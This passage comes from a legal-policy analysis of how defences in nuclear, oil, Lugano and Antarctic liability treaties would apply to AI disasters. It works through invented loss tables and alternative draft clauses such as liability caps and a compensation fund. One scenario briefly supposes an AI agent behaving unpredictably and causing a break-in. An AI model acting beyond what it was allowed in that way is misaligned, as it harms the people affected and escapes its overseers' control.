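In the hospital case, the developer must also prove that the gang meant to cause damage. This should not be very hard, because the gang locked the computers on purpose, which is damage in the ordinary sense, even though it wanted money and may have hoped that nobody would die. The dispute is therefore again about safeguards.

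Not knowing who the attacker was does not automatically defeat the oil defence in the stolen weights case either. Poisoning a reservoir is plainly deliberate, so the developer can prove intent without identifying the attacker. The court still has to decide whether weak security let the thief in.

When a customer misuses a model, victims could also argue against the developer that the defence was never meant to cover customers, but they would probably lose. The argument relies on the IOPC Funds' guidance for claimants, which describes the oil defence as damage "wholly caused by sabotage by a third party". "Sabotage" describes wrecking a data centre better than using a paid subscription to design a virus. But the treaty itself does not use that word and mentions only an intentional act.

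Under the Lugano clause, the court must decide which safety measures were appropriate. Compared with the oil clause, this can hurt victims, because a developer whose filter matched the best in the industry might be excused even though a better one was technically possible. It can also help them, because a developer with no filter would probably have to pay even if no filter could have stopped the group.

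The open weights case is awkward under Lugano because hardly any safety measure still works once the weights are published. The developer would have to argue that the appropriate measure was testing the model before release. That argument is plausible if the tests showed no dangerous abilities, but not if the model could explain how to make a nerve agent.

Lugano covers the agent case in the table, but a member state could change this by entering a reservation. According to the Council of Europe, a reservation may add a defence for "development risks", dangers that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer would then argue that no existing test could have predicted the break-in. An AI convention should not copy this option, because unpredictable behaviour is one of the main hazards it would exist to cover.

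### The peacetime attack on a grid

The peacetime grid attack is disputed under every clause that has defences. Under the nuclear clause, the dispute is over whether burnt-out transformers and deaths make a cyber-attack equivalent to a bombing. The developer could cite the Nuclear Energy Agency, which describes armed conflict and hostilities as "disturbances of an international character". But spying and sanctions are also international disturbances without being armed conflict, so the developer would probably have to pay.

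The oil and Lugano clauses let the developer avoid this argument. A foreign government is a third party, and this one meant to cause damage, so the developer can use the third-party defence without invoking war.

Unlike the oil convention, Lugano also exempts an operator from liability for damage that "resulted necessarily from compliance with a specific order" of a public authority. If the developer's own government carried out the attack and had ordered the developer to provide access, the developer could try to use this defence. The victims would reply that the order to provide access did not make the blackout inevitable. If that argument failed, they could not simply sue the government as the operator, because the Council of Europe says that issuing an order does not by itself make an authority the operator.

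The Antarctic annex does not define terrorism, so a court would have to decide whether a government can commit it. Most people call the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie terrorism, although the man convicted of it was a Libyan intelligence officer. A developer could argue that hackers who cut off the heating in January also meant to terrorise civilians.

In wartime, the same developer would probably have to pay under the Antarctic annex. The annex's belligerency defence requires an act "against the activities of the operator", but the invader attacked the grid, not the developer. If the court accepted the terrorism argument in peacetime, victims would be better protected in war than in peace. The drafters were thinking of attacks on research stations and ships, where the operator is the target. They had no reason to consider an attacker who uses the operator's product against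 someone else.

The Antarctic column also depends heavily on the assumption that the harm is within scope. The annex applies to an "accidental event", and a deliberate poisoning is not accidental in the ordinary sense. The drafters must have meant the word more loosely, since otherwise a terrorism defence would be pointless. But a developer could still rely on the ordinary meaning to resist claims over any deliberate attack. The Nuclear Energy Agency avoids this problem by reading "nuclear incident" as any occurrence that causes nuclear damage, accidental or not. An AI convention should use that wording.

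The ARCH Act does not mention deliberate attacks. If a no-defence clause also left them out, every case in the no-defence column that involves an attacker would be disputed.

### An invented calculation

The number of covered cells is a poor measure of protection, because one pandemic could do more harm than a hundred attacks on hospitals. The next table therefore divides 100 units of expected loss among the disasters. The figures are invented to show how the clauses work and are not a forecast.

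For the disputed cells, the table assumes that the peacetime grid attack is neither war nor terrorism, and that courts use the fault-based reading of "wholly" and apply the Lugano test in the same way. Under these assumptions, the developer pays for the part of each loss that better safeguards would have prevented.

| Disaster | Expected loss | Preventable by better safeguards | Nuclear | Oil and Lugano | Antarctic | No defence |
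|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | 30 | 60% | 30 | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| Hospitals | 8 | 75% | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Peacetime grid | 10 | 40% | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Wartime grid | 12 | Not relevant | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Stolen weights | 12 | 50% | 12 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Open weights | 10 | 80% | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent | 14 | Not relevant | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Data centre | 4 | Not relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
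| **Total** | **100** | | **84** | **56** | **66** | **100** |

The oil column depends more on how courts read "wholly" than on anything else. The oil clause would cover only the 14 units from the agent if courts chose narrow liability, but 84 of the 100 units, the same as the nuclear clause, if they chose broad liability. Lugano has the same range, depending on whether courts find nearly all safeguards appropriate or hardly any.

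How courts classify the peacetime grid attack matters less. If they called it an act of war, the nuclear total would fall from 84 to 74 and the oil total from 56 to 52. If they called it terrorism, the Antarctic total would fall from 66 to 56.

The Antarctic annex covers more than the oil clause, even though it excuses operators for terrorism, because it has no defence for ordinary crime and terrorists cause only 30 of the 100 units in this example. If the pathogen's share grew to 40 units and the other losses shrank in proportion, the two clauses would cover the same amount. Above 40 units, the oil clause would cover more.

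The three attacks by states account for 26 units. The next table shows the effect of halving or doubling that share while changing the other losses in proportion.

| Share of loss due to states | Nuclear | Oil and Lugano | Antarctic | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 92 | 63 | 63 | 100 |
| 26 | 84 | 56 | 66 | 100 |
| 52 | 68 | 42 | 73 | 100 |

The nuclear clause's coverage depends less on how much harm states do than on whether they do it in wartime. The clause would cover everything if all 26 units of state harm came from peacetime attacks, but only 74 units if they all came from open war. A government that expects rivals to attack its grid in peacetime therefore has less reason to worry about a nuclear-style war clause than one that expects cyber-attacks mainly during an invasion.

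### Deleting the third-party defence

The five changes that follow each start from the oil clause, which covers 56 units on the fault-based reading. The simplest change is to replace the third-party defence with a sentence that rules it out:

> A third party's deliberate act does not free the operator from liability or break the chain of causation.

This raises coverage from 56 to 84 units, the same as under the nuclear clause. Victims no longer have to argue about what a better filter would have done, which could save years of litigation. The second half of the sentence stops the developer from reviving the defence as an argument about causation.

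The drawback is that the developer also pays for 28 units of harm that better safeguards would not have prevented. In this example, its expected liability rises by half, and it will pass on the cost or offer fewer services. Developers of open models would be affected most. The convention should keep the oil treaty's unrestricted right of recourse, so that a developer could sue, for example, a government contractor that had rented out hacking tools.

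### Making the defence depend on listed safeguards

Drafters who want to keep the defence could replace Lugano's general word "appropriate" with a list:

> The operator is not liable if it proves that a third party caused the damage on purpose and that every safeguard listed in the Annex for that class of system was in place and working.

The list might require identity checks for users of advanced biology tools, human review of flagged accounts within a day, and a rule that no single employee can copy the weights. A small developer would know in advance what it had to do. A court could check the developer's records against the list instead of hearing weeks of expert evidence.

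If no developer adopted the safeguards, none could use the defence, and the clause would cover 84 units. If every developer adopted them, and they prevented 30 of the 42 units of deliberate harm that better safeguards could have prevented, total loss would fall from 100 to 70 units. The developers would pay only for the 14 units that the agent causes, because they would have done everything on the list. The original oil clause would make them pay for 26 units, because 12 units of preventable harm would remain.

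Safeguards beyond those on the list would have prevented those 12 units of harm. Once a developer meets the list's requirements, it gains nothing under this clause from doing more. The list would also become outdated quickly, since attackers can read it and states may take years to amend an annex.

Lugano does not accept a permit as a defence in itself. An AI convention could similarly require the listed safeguards "and any others appropriate to the danger". That restores the 12 units but also brings back some of the expert evidence. The addition is probably worthwhile, because the list would still be enough to decide the easy cases against developers that had skipped a basic precaution.

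The convention could also borrow Article 10 of Lugano, which requires the court to take account of the "increased danger" of the activity when it weighs evidence of causation. This would help victims if the developer argued that the poisoner had learned everything from a textbook. It would help only modestly, because, according to the Council of Europe, the article does not create a true presumption.

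Open models would need their own list of requirements. If the ordinary list required developers to suspend dangerous users, no developer of an open model could comply, and the list would unintentionally remove the defence for open models.

### Narrowing the war clause

A narrower war clause could read:

> The operator is not liable if it proves that an act in an open armed conflict, fought with physical force, was the direct and sole cause of the damage. An act is not the sole cause if an appropriate safeguard would have prevented the damage.

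The peacetime grid attack would no longer count as war, however many people died. The clause's second sentence is necessary because, as the September 11 ruling showed, a word like "solely" may have little effect on its own.

Suppose appropriate safeguards would have prevented a quarter of the loss from the wartime grid attack, and a working backup would have prevented half the loss from the data centre strike. The developer would then pay for another 5 units, raising coverage only from 56 to 61.

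The gain is small partly because the third-party defence remains, and an invading army is also a third party that intends to cause damage. Even if the drafters deleted the war clause, the developer could use the third-party defence against the same claims, and coverage would again be 61 units. Narrowing the war clause would add much more coverage if the drafters also removed the third-party defence, bringing the total to 89 units.

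The narrower clause has three drawbacks. The developer would need a state guarantee or its own reserves to cover some war damage. Courts would have to investigate a developer's safeguards during or after a war, when records may be lost. And a brief coup, which the present word "insurrection" covers, might not count as an open armed conflict. This gap is acceptable for AI because soldiers staging a brief coup are unlikely to do much damage through a language model, and a developer can guard against their misuse as it can against anyone else's.

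### Making the developer prove who did it

The oil and Lugano clauses already require the operator to prove its defence, but not to identify the attacker. A stricter rule could read:

> To rely on a defence, the operator must prove who committed the act and on whose behalf, using evidence the claimants can examine. A government's accusation alone is not enough.

In the stolen weights case, the attacker is unknown, so the developer loses the defence and pays for the remaining 6 units. If it also cannot prove who was responsible for half of the grid attacks, it pays for another 3 units in peacetime and 6 in wartime. Together, these payments raise coverage from 56 to 71 units.

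This rule would give developers a reason to keep good records and investigate attacks thoroughly. It would also strengthen their incentive to blame somebody, so independent experts would have to examine the records.

The rule is sometimes unfair to developers. Two companies might have equally good security and suffer equally skilful thefts, but one would escape liability because its thief made a mistake and got caught. Compensation could also depend on whether a terrorist group boasted of an attack and proved its role, because the developer would remain liable if the group stayed silent.

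Drafters might try to avoid this by requiring attribution only for the war defence, where the attacker's identity matters. That would achieve little while the third-party defence remained, because a developer that could not prove an attack came from an army would instead argue that some outsider had done it on purpose.

### Liability up to a cap, with a fund above it

The last draft removes the defences but limits what the developer pays:

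> The operator pays for all damage up to $10 billion for each incident, whatever the cause. The fund pays the rest, up to a total of $50 billion.

To test this, we need to know how large each disaster would be if it happened, because a cap affects large losses most. The sizes in the next table are also invented. The other columns divide the same 100 units of expected loss.

| Disaster | Damage if it happens | Developer pays | Fund pays | Nobody pays |
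|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | $300 billion | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Hospitals | $5 billion | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Peacetime grid | $20 billion | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wartime grid | $40 billion | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Stolen weights | $30 billion | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Open weights | $10 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent | $20 billion | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Data centre | $2 billion | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **42** | **33** | **25** |

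Victims would receive 75 units, more than the 56 under the uncapped oil clause. They would also be paid sooner, because nobody would have to classify the attack first.

But the developer pays only 42 units, less than under the oil clause, even though it has no defences. The cap especially weakens its incentive to prevent a pandemic. Removing the third-party defence would make the developer pay for another 12 units of pathogen damage without a cap, but only another 0.4 of a unit with it. A negotiator worried mainly about a pandemic would therefore have made a poor bargain by accepting a low cap in exchange for deleting the defence.

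Removing the cap for reckless developers, or letting the fund recover money from those with poor safeguards, would restore some of the incentive. But a developer that could not pay $300 billion would still ignore much of the risk.

A $50 billion scheme would be far larger than anything the oil industry has tested. A tanker owner's liability is capped at no more than 89.77 million SDRs, about $122 million at the 2020 exchange rate. According to IOPC Funds, the oil funds had been involved in nearly 160 incidents by 2025 and had paid a total of about $1 billion in compensation. A single AI disaster could require $40 billion from the AI fund. More than 120 states have joined the oil scheme, which suggests governments like this arrangement, but not that they would accept it at forty times the cost.

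The Swiss act shows how a state can cover risks that insurers exclude. The operator must have private cover of at least 1 billion francs, and the government decides which risks the insurer may exclude. The federal government covers damage from any risk the insurer does exclude, up to about €1.2 billion plus 10 per cent for interest and costs, and charges operators according to the risk of each plant. Insurers cannot use policy exclusions against victims, so a victim of an attack does not have to read the policy to find out who will pay.

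The Bundesversammlung also provided for victims who cannot identify the liable operator. The government compensates them from general funds up to the same limit and can recover the money if the operator is later identified. An AI convention would need this rule for stolen models, because victims may be able to show that an AI system attacked them but not whose it was.

The word "incident" needs a careful definition because the cap applies to each incident. The nuclear and oil treaties treat a series of occurrences with the same origin as a single incident. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives the example of a radiation release that stops and starts again but comes from one phenomenon.

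The gang that locked forty hospitals probably caused one incident under this rule. But if ten unrelated gangs used the same flaw in a model's safeguards and each did $10 billion of damage, the developer would argue that the attacks were one incident because they came from one flaw, and that it owes $10 billion in total. The victims would count ten incidents and claim $100 billion. The convention should treat each attacker's campaign as a separate incident, because otherwise a developer that had reached its cap would have little financial reason to fix the flaw before the next gang used it.
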